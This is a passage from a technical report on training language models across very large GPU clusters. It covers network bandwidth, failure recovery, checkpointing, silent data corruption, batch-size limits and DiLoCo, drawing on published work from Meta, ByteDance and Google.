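Bandwidth falls as well. The links that leave a zone have an oversubscription of 1:2.8, so the GPUs in the zone could together send 2.8 times as much data as those links can carry. If all of them sent data out of the zone at once, each would get about 36% of its normal speed. The same ratio applies between buildings. The network for Llama 3 had a ratio of 1:7, which would have left each GPU with 14% of its normal speed.

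### Which exchanges run where

These ratios largely determine where each form of parallelism can run. In Llama 3 405B's layout, for example, each GPU took part in about 500 tensor-parallel exchanges per six-second training step, and each exchange summed about 270 MB of activations across eight GPUs. With rings, every GPU would send about 240 GB per training step. That would take 0.3 seconds over the NVLink of a GB300 and 2.4 seconds over its 100 GB per second network connection. At 36% of that network speed, it would take 6.7 seconds, longer than the entire training step. Each exchange would also involve 14 ring steps, so a training step would incur about 7,000 latencies, and the GPUs could do little other work in the meantime.

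Gradients are much easier to send over a slow network. Each GPU in that layout held 3.2 billion parameters. Summing their gradients at 4 bytes each and distributing the updated parameters at 2 bytes each requires sending about 19 GB per step. Even at 36 GB per second, this takes half a second, and much of the transfer overlaps with the backward pass.

Meta can therefore run data parallelism across buildings while keeping tensor parallelism on the fastest links, as it did for Llama 3. Expert and pipeline parallelism fall in between, with medium-sized messages that overlap only partly with computation. Si and colleagues report that pipeline transfers often leave the rack and may cross zones.

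For training on about 100,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues settled on 10 to 20 replicas of several thousand GPUs each, with each replica inside one zone or building. GPUs in the same position in different replicas sum their gradients in a ring, so each ring has at most about 20 members, however many GPUs the cluster has. The team expected to exchange 200 to 500 MB at a time in groups of up to 16. By the formula for communication time, bandwidth matters far more than latency at that size, even with the long delays between buildings, so a ring works well.

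### Congestion

GPUs that do the same work tend to finish at the same time and then all start sending their results. If too much traffic heads for the same switch port, the switch holds the excess in a buffer. That data arrives late, and if the buffer fills, senders have to pause or resend lost data.

Sending too little at a time also wastes capacity. To keep a link busy, a GPU needs an amount of data in transit equal to the link's bandwidth times its latency. At 100 GB per second and 20 microseconds, this is 2 MB. NCCL copied data through intermediate buffers in pieces of 128 to 512 KB, which were too small for Meta's longer links.

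Meta replaced this with software that sends data directly from one GPU's memory to another's. The change alone was disappointing, because whole messages now entered the network at once and filled the switches' buffers. Si and colleagues therefore cut messages into segments and limited how many could be in transit, with higher limits for more distant GPUs. Together with better load balancing and changes to the switches, this reduced the build-up in the buffers to about a tenth of its level with Llama 3. Meta's new communication software as a whole shortened Llama 4's training steps by up to 12%.

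The ring helps too, since each GPU exchanges data with only two others, which is partly why Salpekar and colleagues chose it for the gradient exchange. Recursive halving would need fewer steps, but each GPU would exchange data with several distant GPUs over the oversubscribed links.

### Stragglers

In synchronous training, no replica can update its parameters until the gradients of all replicas have arrived. A single slow GPU, or straggler, therefore slows the entire run. If one GPU in 100,000 takes 10% longer than the others on every step, training may take 10% longer.

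Rare delays also become common at this scale. If each GPU independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being delayed in a given step, delays affect about 1% of steps with 1,000 GPUs and about 63% with 100,000.

Links can cause the same problem. A cable with a high error rate may keep working, but some of its data has to be sent again. Karfakis and colleagues explain that the damage depends on where the cable is. A weak link between two pipeline stages can stall the pipeline, while other traffic may take another path.

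Stragglers are hard to find because nearly every GPU in the cluster appears to be waiting. A collective operation takes a long time for GPUs that join early and a short time for the last to join, so Meta looks for the GPU with the lowest total time in these operations, which is probably the slow one. If a run stops completely, Meta's software traces which operations are waiting for which others, and then which GPUs have failed to join. Salpekar and colleagues tested this by deliberately causing about 1,500 failures, and the software identified the correct server in 97.8% of cases. However, the test jobs used only hundreds of GPUs and the failures made them hang, so the test provides little evidence of how well Meta can find a GPU that is merely slow.

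### Prometheus

Meta's newest cluster, Prometheus, is in New Albany, Ohio. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) presents its first phase as the infrastructure behind the company's Muse models. According to Exame, the cluster has hundreds of thousands of GPUs so far, and Meta plans to expand it to about a million.

Meta announced Prometheus as a one-gigawatt cluster, which is hard to reconcile with a million GPUs. According to Hardwareluxx, a GB300 rack of 72 GPUs draws about 135 kilowatts, so a gigawatt would power only about 530,000 GPUs, even if none of it went to cooling. A million GPUs would need considerably more power, unless Meta counts GPUs differently.

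Power also helps explain why such clusters spread over many buildings. *Meta's GB200 cluster* (Lockwood, 2026) describes one with 83,000 GPUs in five 30-megawatt buildings, or about 16,600 per building.

Meta connected the buildings of Prometheus by adding a layer of Ethernet switches, called backend aggregation, above the buildings' own networks. Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026) gives a capacity of 16 to 48 petabits per second between a pair of regions, enough for 20,000 to 60,000 GPUs to send at their full 800 gigabits per second. The typical oversubscription between a building's network and this layer is 4.5:1, a tighter limit than the 2.8:1 of Meta's earlier network. At 4.5:1, each GPU has about 22 GB per second if all of them send through the layer at once.

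Some of the buildings are more than 100 km apart, according to Hardwareluxx. Light takes about half a millisecond to travel that far through fibre. A gradient ring of 16 replicas, with 30 steps, would lose about 15 ms per pass to this delay. That is very little compared with the 20 seconds that a training step took in Meta's runs on about 100,000 GPUs. Sending 19 GB of gradients and parameters at 22 GB per second would take just under a second. Tensor parallelism over the same distance would add about 3.5 seconds of delay per step with Llama 3's 7,000 latencies, before counting the transfers themselves. Meta accordingly tries to keep urgent exchanges within the local networks. (Training across more distant sites may require the replicas to exchange results less often.)

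Long cables also require switches with larger buffers. A switch can signal the sender to stop when its buffer is filling up, but over 100 km the signal takes half a millisecond to arrive, and the data already in the cable keeps coming for another half millisecond. At 800 gigabits per second, that adds up to 100 MB for each link. Meta therefore uses switches with deep buffers for the long connections. Some of its building networks have switches with small buffers, so it keeps those networks close to the aggregation layer.

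Prometheus also mixes hardware generations. It contains GB200 and GB300 systems, and Meta plans to add Nvidia's Vera Rubin. In conference slides, Meta (2025) said that cost and limited supply can push developers towards such mixtures. But if a synchronous run gives every GPU the same amount of work, the newer chips finish early and wait for the older ones. For example, Hardwareluxx reports that GB300 performs some attention operations about twice as fast as GB200. One remedy is to build each replica from a single type of chip and give the faster replicas a larger share of the batch.

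## Hardware failures and recovery

A slow GPU delays a synchronous run, but a failed one usually stops it, and the part of the training state held in its memory is lost. In most systems, the developer must then replace the faulty server and restart the whole job from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the training state. Effective training time is the share of elapsed time a run spends making progress rather than stalling or repeating lost work.

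### Why failures increase with size

If servers fail independently and at the same rate, a job on twice as many servers fails twice as often:

**time between failures = 1 ÷ (number of servers × failures per server per day)**

*Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik et al., 2024) compared this rule with 11 months of records from two Meta clusters with 24,000 A100s between them. On the larger cluster, the rule closely matched the failures of jobs with 32 to 4,096 GPUs. But one cluster had 6.5 failures per 1,000 servers per day and the other had 2.3. At the higher rate, a job on 16,384 GPUs would fail every 1.8 hours and one on 131,072 GPUs every 14 minutes.

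Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions over 54 days while training Llama 3 405B on 16,384 GPUs, or about one every three hours. With eight GPUs per server, that is 3.8 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. Meta attributed about 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. The run still achieved more than 90% effective training time, and automated tools handled all but three of the interruptions without much human help.

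A later Meta job used about 32,000 GPUs, twice as many as the earlier one. Salpekar and colleagues report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, so the time between interruptions fell only to about 2.6 hours. Hardware again accounted for 78% of interruptions. GPU memory was the biggest single cause, at 23%. Faulty arithmetic units in the GPUs had once been the top cause, but Meta had reduced their share to 7%, partly by removing malfunctioning GPUs more aggressively. Effective training time was 95 to 97%, so each interruption took about five to eight minutes from training.

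### Restarting the whole job

A synchronous restart has four main steps, which Salpekar and colleagues timed on up to 98,304 GPUs:

1. **Replacing the server.** If Meta returns all GPUs to its internal cloud and requests a new set, this can take five minutes. Keeping a few spare servers ready makes it much faster.
2. **Reconnecting the GPUs.** The communication library has to set up its connections again. This took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,304, even with Meta's own faster version of the library.
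3. **Loading the checkpoint.** Every GPU starts its software, passes a health check and loads its part of the saved state. The time for this hardly grew with the number of GPUs.
4. **Running the first step.** The first training step can take several minutes instead of the usual 20 seconds, because the software has to compile code and prepare the training data.

The whole process took up to ten minutes at the largest size. Meta could not repeat the measurements often enough to average out chance variation, because each test occupied nearly 100,000 GPUs.

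With 100,000 GPUs, the team expected a failure every 18 minutes. Ten minutes of recovery would leave eight minutes for training:

(18 − 10) ÷ 18 = 44%

The result depends heavily on the figure of 18 minutes between failures. At the failure rate of the 32,000-GPU job, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs in 12,500 servers would have about 29 failures a day, or one every 50 minutes. The same ten-minute recovery would then leave 80% of the time for training.

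Salpekar and colleagues call the 18 minutes an estimate in one place and production data in another, and they don't explain how they derived it. It may come from the less reliable of Meta's two A100 clusters, whose rate of 6.5 failures per 1,000 servers per day works out to 18 minutes between failures on 98,304 GPUs. If so, the 44% combines the failure rate of an older research cluster with the recovery time of a newer and much larger one. A new cluster might well fail more often per server than the 32,000-GPU job did, but the paper includes no failure count at 100,000 GPUs to confirm this.

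### How often to save a checkpoint

The 44% figure also leaves out repeated work, since a restarted run has to redo every step since its last checkpoint. Saving every 100 steps, as Meta does for its permanent copies, means saving about every 33 minutes. A run that failed every 18 minutes would usually fail again before it reached the next checkpoint.

Saving more often reduces the repeated work but takes time itself. Let *c* be the time that one checkpoint adds to the run, *M* the time between failures and *T* the interval between checkpoints. Saving takes up a share *c*/*T* of the run. A failure destroys half an interval of work on average, so repeated work takes up *T*/(2*M*). The total is smallest when the two shares are equal, which gives the Young–Daly rule:

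**best interval = √(2 × checkpoint cost × time between failures)**

Some examples:

| Time between failures | Checkpoint cost | Best interval | Time lost to saving and repeating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 1 minute | 19 minutes | 11% |
| 50 minutes | 1 minute | 10 minutes | 20% |
| 18 minutes | 1 minute | 6 minutes | 33% |
| 18 minutes | 1 second | 46 seconds | 4% |

These losses are in addition to the time the restart takes. The rule is an approximation that works best when the time needed to save a checkpoint and the interval between checkpoints are both short compared with the time between failures.

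Kokolis and colleagues combine the two kinds of loss in a formula for long, high-priority runs:

**effective training time ≈ (1 − (restart time + interval ÷ 2) ÷ time between failures) ÷ (1 + checkpoint cost ÷ interval)**

A job using 12,000 GPUs on the less reliable cluster would fail about every 2.5 hours. If saving a checkpoint and restarting take five minutes each, the best interval between checkpoints is 38 minutes, and the job spends about 74% of its time on effective training. The researchers calculate that to reach 90%, Meta would have to either cut the failure rate by about 85% or save each checkpoint in around ten seconds.

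A checkpoint of a model the size of Llama 3 405B, including its parameters and optimizer state, comes to about 5.7 TB. Writing this to remote storage is slow, but training doesn't have to wait for it. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu et al., 2025) describes a system called ByteRobust, in which each GPU copies its part of the state to its own server's memory and sends a second copy to another server when the training network is idle. In a test on 16,384 GPUs, a checkpoint held up training for 0.02 seconds, compared with 13 seconds for the ordinary method in Megatron-LM. ByteDance could therefore save after every step and lose less than 1% of its training speed.

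### Continuing without the failed replica

Low-overhead checkpoints reduce the work repeated after a failure, but all GPUs still have to wait for the restart. Meta's FT-HSDP (fault-tolerant hybrid sharded data parallelism) avoids most of this wait. Each replica holds a full copy of the model, so the others can continue when one fails.

Salpekar and colleagues tested the method with 12 replicas of 8,192 H100s each. A failure and recovery proceed as follows:

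1. A GPU breaks, and its replica stops taking part in the gradient exchange. The other replicas detect this when they have waited 60 seconds for a response.
2. Each surviving replica checks whether all its GPUs received the complete gradient sum before the failure. If they did, the replica updates its parameters. If even one did not, they all discard their gradients and prepare to repeat the step.
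3. The 11 healthy replicas form a new ring and continue training. Each step now covers 11/12 of the usual amount of data.
4. The failed replica gets a replacement server, restarts its software and reconnects its own GPUs in the background.
5. At the start of a later step, say step 100, the repaired replica copies the parameters and optimizer state as they stood after step 99 from the healthy replicas. The healthy replicas meanwhile calculate their gradients for step 100.
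6. The repaired replica has no gradients to contribute, so it sends zeros. It receives the same sum as the others and makes the same update, and from step 101 it processes its own share of the data again.

The zeros solve a common problem in replicated systems. While a recovering machine copies the current state, the other machines keep updating theirs, so the copy is out of date when it arrives. A database replica would have to carry out every operation it had missed. In training, the result of a step is one summed gradient, which the repaired replica can apply without having computed any part of it. The copy is safe to make during the step because the healthy replicas don't change their parameters until the step ends.

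If a failure interrupts an exchange halfway, some replicas may have the full sum while others do not. The replicas with the sum move on to the next step, and the others catch up in the same way as a repaired replica. No training data is lost, because the failed replica later resumes its own data where it stopped.

Meta had to write its own all-reduce for this because Nvidia's library, NCCL, requires a fixed group of GPUs. NCCL also runs the exchange on the GPUs, which are poorly suited to decisions such as which GPUs to drop and which errors to retry. In Meta's version, the CPUs handle these decisions while the GPUs still move and add up the data. It was about as fast as NCCL in tests with up to 16 GPUs.

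#### How much time it saves

Repairing a replica still takes ten minutes, but the team expects the whole cluster to stall for only three of them. For the other seven, it runs at 11/12 of its capacity. With a failure every 18 minutes, this gives:

(8 + 7 × 11/12) ÷ 18 = 80%

(The paper prints 11/18 instead of 11/12, but only 11/12 gives the 80% that it reports.)

When Meta shut down one replica in a test, the others took about three minutes to detect the failure and repeat the step. The replica's return later delayed them by another 100 seconds, for a total of about 4.7 minutes. Meta traced 90 seconds of this to two avoidable causes, a bug and a mechanism that prevents sudden changes in the cluster's power use, which reacted when all the GPUs stopped at once. Meta fixed the bug and found a solution for the other delay, but it had not repeated the test when it published the result. It has therefore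 not yet measured a total stall of three minutes at full scale.

The benefit also depends on the failure rate:

| Time between failures | Full restart | Replicas, 3-minute stall | Replicas, 4.7-minute stall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 minutes | 44% | 80% | 72% |
| 50 minutes | 80% | 93% | 90% |

Even if failures occur only every 50 minutes and cause the longer stall, the gain of ten percentage points is equivalent to about 10,000 extra GPUs in a cluster of 100,000.

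#### Effects on the model

A run that keeps losing and regaining replicas trains on a varying amount of data per step, which could make the model worse. Meta did not have the resources to train a full-size model twice to test this, so it used 256 H100s to train small mixture-of-experts models, with 3 billion active parameters, on 500 billion tokens. During training, it shut down up to three replicas at a time for as long as 4,000 steps.

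Prediction error fluctuated more after the failures, but over the whole run the team found no clear difference from normal training, in prediction error or on texts covering code, reasoning, mathematics and general topics. Making smaller parameter updates while replicas were missing reduced the fluctuations. Scaling the learning rate, which controls the size of the updates, by the square root of the share of healthy replicas worked best.

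The 98,304-GPU test used a very different model, a dense one with several trillion parameters. Salpekar and colleagues acknowledge that small experiments may not predict what happens at that size, although developers routinely use them to choose other training settings. The full-scale test was too short to compare finished models.

### ByteDance's faster restarts

ByteDance still restarts the whole job after a failure, but tries to lose as little time as possible. Its ByteRobust system checks the network, GPUs and servers every few seconds. If a check clearly identifies a faulty server, the system removes it at once. Otherwise it runs further tests, and if these find nothing, it restarts the job, since many faults are temporary. If the job fails again, ByteRobust undoes recent changes to the training code.

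Some failures make a job hang without producing an error message. ByteRobust then compares which function each process is running. Most healthy processes should be at the same point, so the exceptions indicate where the fault is. The system removes the whole group of servers the exceptions belong to, such as one pipeline of eight, although typically only one or two are faulty. Identifying the faulty servers first would keep thousands of GPUs idle for longer.

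ByteDance keeps enough spare servers, with their software already installed, to cover 99% of the simultaneous failures it expects. In a test with 1,024 servers, that meant four spares. Replacing servers this way was up to 10.9 times as fast as stopping the job and requesting all servers again.

Engineers also interrupt runs deliberately to change code or data. Such changes accounted for 17% of the incidents on ByteDance's training platform over three months. ByteRobust holds non-urgent changes until the next failure and applies them during the same restart, but by default it waits no longer than 24 hours.

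Wan and colleagues report up to 97% effective training time for a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs. ByteRobust resolved 175 incidents during the job, about two a day. If the job lost 3% of its time, each incident took an average of about 22 minutes from training. That loss is small at two incidents a day, but if incidents came every 18 minutes, it would leave no time for training. The 97% figure is therefore not evidence that full restarts would work well on 100,000 GPUs.

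### Simulations of 600,000 GPUs

In *SPARe*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2026) simulated a cluster of 600,000 H100s with a failure every five minutes and a restart time of one hour, so restarts took longer than the training between them. The five-minute interval is based on Llama 3's failure rate; at the lower rate of Meta's 32,000-GPU job, failures would occur about every eight minutes. Increasing Meta's ten-minute restart time in proportion to the number of GPUs gives roughly an hour. That scaling is pessimistic because some parts of Meta's restart took hardly any longer as the number of GPUs grew.

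A run that relied on checkpoints alone completed only a few steps in these simulations. The traditional remedy is to have several replicas process the same data. If each share of a batch goes to three replicas, the run can continue as long as one of the three survives, but every step takes three times the work.

SPARe also assigns each share of the batch to several replicas, but each replica lists its shares in a different order. Until a replica fails, each one processes only the first share on its list, and together they cover the batch. When a replica fails, SPARe reorders the lists so that another replica takes over the missing share. Unlike FT-HSDP, SPARe keeps the full batch and leaves the gradient unchanged.

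The disadvantage is that a single failure doubles the length of a step, because a replica with two shares takes twice as long and all the others have to wait for it. Further failures add little time at first because many replicas can process a second share in that same period. With 600 replicas and 20 shares on each list, SPARe could survive an average of 426 failures before it needed a full restart, but each step took about 2.8 times as long as normal.

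Shorter lists gave the best overall results. The simulated runs took 2.3 to 2.9 times as long as they would have without failures, compared with 3.9 to 6.1 times for traditional replication, a reduction of 40 to 52%. Even so, a three-month run would still take about seven to nine months with SPARe. Lee and colleagues did not simulate FT-HSDP, which would avoid the doubling by training on smaller batches and return repaired replicas to the run.

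### Silent data corruption

Some faulty chips keep working but calculate wrong results without reporting an error, a problem called silent data corruption. *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) lists causes including manufacturing defects that tests missed, weak parts that fail early, and gradual wear. A defect may produce errors only at certain temperatures or voltages, or with certain inputs, so a chip that gives wrong results one day can pass a test the next.

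Such errors spread through the gradient exchange. One corrupted value makes the summed gradient wrong, and every replica then applies that sum to its copy of the model. Restoring the latest checkpoint does not help if it was saved after the error occurred.

Meta attributed six of Llama 3's interruptions to silent corruption. In the later job on 32,000 GPUs, silent corruption and other numerical errors caused 37 interruptions, all on seven servers. Finding the cause took between several hours and several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion suddenly jumped by more than 10 million. Meta identified the server holding that part of the model and confirmed the fault with diagnostic tools.

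#### Finding the faulty server

Developers watch for sudden jumps in the prediction error or the gradients, and for NaN ("not a number"), the value a computer returns for an undefined calculation. To find the server responsible, they can switch off optimisations that make results vary slightly between runs, then give every server the same small training job. Any server whose result doesn't match the others bit for bit is suspect.

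ByteDance uses such a test because Nvidia's diagnostic tool detected only 70% of the faulty machines in its clusters. If the test finds nothing and neither restarting nor undoing code changes helps, ByteRobust replays a smaller version of the training job on groups of servers. Wan and colleagues give an example with 24 servers, numbered 0 to 23:

- The first replay uses six groups of four consecutive servers. The error appears in the group with servers 12 to 15.
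- The second replay uses six new groups, each containing every sixth server. The error appears in the group with servers 1, 7, 13 and 19.
- Only server 13 is in both groups, so it must be the faulty one.

Two replays are enough to find a faulty server, even in a large cluster, if it is the only one and the error occurs both times. An intermittent defect may not cause the error in each replay. ByteDance once needed more than eight hours of stress tests to find the GPUs causing an error that it could not reproduce reliably.

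#### Damage to the model

Tyagi and colleagues studied what happens when a fault goes undetected. They simulated defects in the H100's circuit design to see what errors would result, then introduced those errors into 7,664 training runs of two small GPT-2 models. Each run used 16 GPUs, one of which was faulty.

Between 57% and 76% of the runs, depending on the model and number format, produced a model whose prediction quality was within 1% of normal. Errors in up to 1% of the training steps had no measurable effect on prediction quality. More frequent errors were riskier, and errors early in training did the most damage.

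The number format made a large difference to how runs responded to a fault. For the smaller model, 17% of runs in FP16, a 16-bit format, crashed and another 11% finished with changed prediction quality. In 8-bit format, 42% crashed but only 0.5% finished with changed prediction quality, so a developer would almost always have noticed a fault that affected the run.

Watching for NaN values or jumps in the prediction error did not catch every failure. In some runs, the error curve looked normal while the parameters moved steadily away from those of a healthy run. Some of the resulting models scored near normal on next-token prediction but did worse on tests of reading and language understanding.

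These two models had at most 355 million parameters, so the percentages may not apply to frontier models. Hidden damage changed prediction quality in 14% of the larger model's FP16 runs, compared with 11% of the smaller model's, but two small models are too few to establish a trend.

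## Limits to spreading one run more widely

Even if no hardware ever failed, doubling the number of chips would rarely halve the time it takes to train a model. The developer can enlarge the batch so that the extra chips have more text to process in each training step, but beyond some size this does little to improve the model. The developer can instead split the same batch into smaller pieces, but then the chips spend more of each step waiting for data.

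### The critical batch size

The gradient from one batch is an estimate of the gradient that all possible training text would give. The estimate is mostly noise when the batch is very small. Once the batch is so large that any two batches give nearly the same gradient, doubling it doubles the arithmetic but barely improves the update.

McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, derived a formula for the progress that one step can make:

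**progress per step = largest possible progress ÷ (1 + noise scale ÷ batch size)**

The noise scale measures how much the gradients of individual examples vary relative to the size of the average gradient. When the batch size equals the noise scale, a training step makes half the progress it could make with an arbitrarily large batch.

For a whole run, this leads to a trade-off between the number of steps *S* and the number of training examples *E* that a model needs to reach a given level of performance:

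**(S ÷ S_min − 1) × (E ÷ E_min − 1) = 1**

*S*_min is the number of steps needed with enormous batches, and *E*_min is the number of examples needed with tiny ones. The critical batch size is *E*_min ÷ *S*_min.

Suppose a model needs at least 1 million steps and at least 10 trillion tokens. Its critical batch size is then 10 million tokens, and the formula gives these options:

| Tokens per batch | Steps | Total tokens |
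|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | 5 million | 12.5 trillion |
| 5 million | 3 million | 15 trillion |
| 10 million | 2 million | 20 trillion |
| 20 million | 1.5 million | 30 trillion |
| 40 million | 1.25 million | 50 trillion |

At the critical batch size, the run takes twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum number of tokens. If the developer doubles both the batch and the number of chips, each step takes as long as before, but the run still needs 1.5 million steps. It therefore finishes in 75% of the original time and uses 50% more computation. Doubling both again shortens the remaining time by only 17%.

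McCandlish and colleagues found that the noise scale predicted the largest useful batch to within about a factor of ten on tasks ranging from image recognition to video games. But their derivation assumes a simpler optimizer than Adam.

### How it grows with data and model size

Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, measured the limit directly on OLMo 1B and 7B, two open models from the Allen Institute for AI. They continued training from checkpoints at different points in the run, using several batch sizes for 2 billion tokens each, and looked for the largest batch that did not noticeably increase the prediction error. This definition of the critical batch size is stricter than McCandlish's, under which a run at the critical batch size needs twice the minimum amount of data.

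The critical batch size was close to zero at the start of training, rose quickly and levelled off at about 17 million tokens. It was similar for both models, although one had seven times as many parameters as the other. The noise scale underestimated the critical batch size by several orders of magnitude, so it was not a usable substitute.

A developer can therefore start with small batches and enlarge them during the run. Merrill and colleagues retrained OLMo 1B this way, doubling the batch size twice, and reached a slightly lower error with 43% fewer steps.

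The amount of training data matters more than the size of the model. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses a rule that Zhang and colleagues had fitted to earlier experiments:

**critical batch size in tokens = 22.91 × (training tokens)^0.47**

By this rule, doubling the data raises the critical batch size by only 39%, so the number of steps still increases by 44%. For Llama 3's 15.6 trillion tokens, the rule gives a critical batch size of 36 million tokens, more than twice the batch size Meta used. That is an extrapolation, since the paper applied the rule to at most 152 billion tokens. If the critical batch size levels off, as it did for the OLMo models, the rule will overestimate it for very long runs.

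Newer results support the role of data but differ on the exact values. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) cites 2025 work in which the critical batch size grew with computation, mostly because larger runs used more tokens. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) tested batches of up to 2 million tokens in runs of 10.4 billion tokens. The largest batch raised the prediction error by no more than 0.004, although the rule gives a critical size of 1.2 million tokens for such a run.

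A batch can also be too small. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) distinguishes the critical batch size from the optimal batch size, which gives the best final model, and notes that the cost of experiments has limited research on the optimal size.

### The shortest possible run

Training steps have to run one after another, and so do the layers within a step. Each matrix multiplication takes a minimum time, however small it is, and exchanging the result adds a delay. In *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) assume that the two total 9 microseconds. They measured a minimum of about half that for the multiplication alone on an A100.

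Their simplified model has two successive multiplications per layer in each direction:

**shortest step = 4 × number of layers × 9 microseconds**

For the 126 layers of Llama 3 405B, latency adds up to 4.5 milliseconds per step. The actual steps took about six seconds each, so latency was far from being the limiting factor. If each step took only 4.5 milliseconds, the whole run would take about 75 minutes.

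For much larger models, the floor does set a limit. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume a run of three months, batches of 4 million tokens, 100 layers and 20 training tokens per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found to make good use of computation. The limit follows in four steps:

1. Each training step takes at least 3.6 milliseconds, so three months allow about 2.2 billion steps.
2. At 4 million tokens per step, the model can train on 8.6 × 10¹⁵ tokens.
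3. At 20 tokens per parameter, it can have 4.3 × 10¹⁴ parameters.
4. The formula for training FLOP then gives about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

Under these assumptions, no number of chips could complete a larger run in three months. Even a run of that size would leave most of the chips idle most of the time. Keeping them busy would require a run about one-ninth as large.

### When data cannot move fast enough

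Bandwidth becomes a problem much earlier. With 8-bit numbers, an H100 can perform about 300 multiply-and-add operations in the time it takes to move one byte to or from its memory. At that ratio, multiplying two 900-by-900 matrices takes about as much time for the arithmetic as for moving the data. Halving both dimensions cuts the arithmetic to an eighth but the data only to a quarter, so the chip has to wait for data. The same problem affects the links between chips.

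Larger runs force developers to split the work into smaller pieces. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run with 100 times the computation trains ten times as many parameters on ten times as many tokens. It needs 100 times as many chips to finish in the same time. But if batch size and number of layers grow at the same rate, only ten times as many chips can work at full efficiency.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated many ways to divide a three-month run and looked for the size at which utilisation fell below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain:

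| Hardware | Dense model | Mixture-of-experts model |
|---|---|---|
| H100s in servers of eight | 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| The same with a tenth of the latency | 1 × 10²⁹ | 7 × 10²⁸ |
| NVLink speed across the whole cluster | 4 × 10²⁹ | 7 × 10²⁹ |
| Both improvements | 5 × 10³¹ | 1 × 10³² |

The first threshold is about 40 times the size of Grok 4's training run. If the largest runs keep growing fivefold a year, a run will reach it a little over two years after Grok 4's. The simulation is optimistic in some respects, since it ignores hardware failures and assumes that every expert receives the same number of tokens. Money may also run out first, since a run of 10³⁰ FLOP would cost more than a trillion dollars at September 2024 rental prices.

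Newer hardware has only partly relaxed the bandwidth assumption. A GB200 or GB300 rack, with 72 GPUs on NVLink, falls between the first and third rows of the table. Outside the rack, each GPU's connection has doubled from 50 to 100 GB per second, but in Nvidia's tests a GB200 did nearly three times as much arithmetic per second as an H100. Latency may have become worse for exchanges between buildings.

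Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's assumption about batch size looks too cautious. They assumed 40,000 tokens per layer, while Llama 3 had about 127,000. In the simplified formula, the threshold grows with the square of the batch size per layer, so this difference alone would raise the threshold tenfold.

The limit for future runs depends on how fast batch size can grow with training computation. The simulation's standard scenario assumes it grows with the sixth root. At 20 tokens per parameter, Zhang's rule implies growth closer to the fourth root, and an earlier DeepSeek study found growth near the cube root. Using DeepSeek's figure in the simulation raised the first threshold from 2 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10³³ FLOP. The lower threshold is therefore better read as a point where developers may need larger batches or faster links, rather than as a firm ceiling.

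### DiLoCo

Another approach is to let distant groups of chips train separately and exchange results only occasionally. DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, is the best-known method of this kind. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a team at Google DeepMind and Google Research, describes its two loops:

1. Several groups of chips, called learners, start with identical copies of the model and receive different training data.
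2. In the inner loop, each learner trains its copy for a set number of steps with an ordinary optimizer such as AdamW, a variant of Adam.
3. Each learner subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with. The difference is its outer gradient.
4. In the outer loop, the system averages the outer gradients, and a second optimizer uses the average to update the starting parameters. All learners continue from the result.

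Suppose a parameter starts at 1.00 and two learners change it to 0.90 and 0.94. Their outer gradients are 0.10 and 0.06, which average 0.08. Simple averaging would set the parameter to 0.92. DiLoCo's outer optimizer also uses the direction of updates from earlier rounds, which produces a much better model than averaging alone.

If the learners exchange results every 500 steps rather than after every step, they send 500 times less data. Verda's *Datacenter-as-a-Computer (DaaC) and the Path to Global-DaaC for LLM Training* gives roughly this interval for the original experiments, in which eight learners matched ordinary training. But the learners still had to send the whole model at once, so the links needed as much capacity as before to avoid long waits. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, sends fragments of the model at different times while training continues.

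In both versions, the learners still had to wait for the slowest one. Decoupled DiLoCo removes this wait. A central program on ordinary CPUs collects a fragment from the learners that are ready, updates it and sends it back. The team used 24 fragments and exchanged each one every 24 steps, so one fragment was due at every step.

The central program can update a fragment with data from a single learner, but it works better if it uses any spare time to wait for data from others. The team tested this with two generations of Google's TPUs that ran at different speeds. Without the short wait, the model's average score fell from 55.3 to 51.4 on text tests and from 37.0 to 25.7 on image tests. Waiting for all eight learners kept the scores up but left 16% of the capacity unused.

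#### How much communication it saves

The team calculated the bandwidth needed to train a model of 5 billion parameters across eight data centers while spending 95% of the time on computation. Each step was assumed to take one second:

| Method | Gigabits per second |
|---|---|
| Ordinary data parallelism | 198 |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 16-bit numbers | 3.3 |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 4-bit numbers | 0.84 |

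*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), Google DeepMind's announcement of the method, compares the first and last figures. Making exchanges less frequent and overlapping them with computation accounts for a factor of 60, and number compression for the remaining factor of four. In a small test, 4-bit compression increased the prediction error by 0.09%, but 2-bit compression increased it by 32%.

DiLoCo reduces traffic between learners, but it does not remove the latency floor, because each learner still has to take its steps in sequence and needs fast links inside its own group. The number of learners may also be limited. With a model of 2 billion parameters, going from 8 to 16 learners left text scores unchanged but lowered the average image score from 37.6 to 33.6. The researchers expect larger models and longer training to reduce this loss.

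*Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) relaxes the exchange further by letting the learners' parameters differ after each round, as long as they stay close. In its experiments, this reduced the time lost to communication, and the models learned about as well as with DiLoCo.

#### How good the models are

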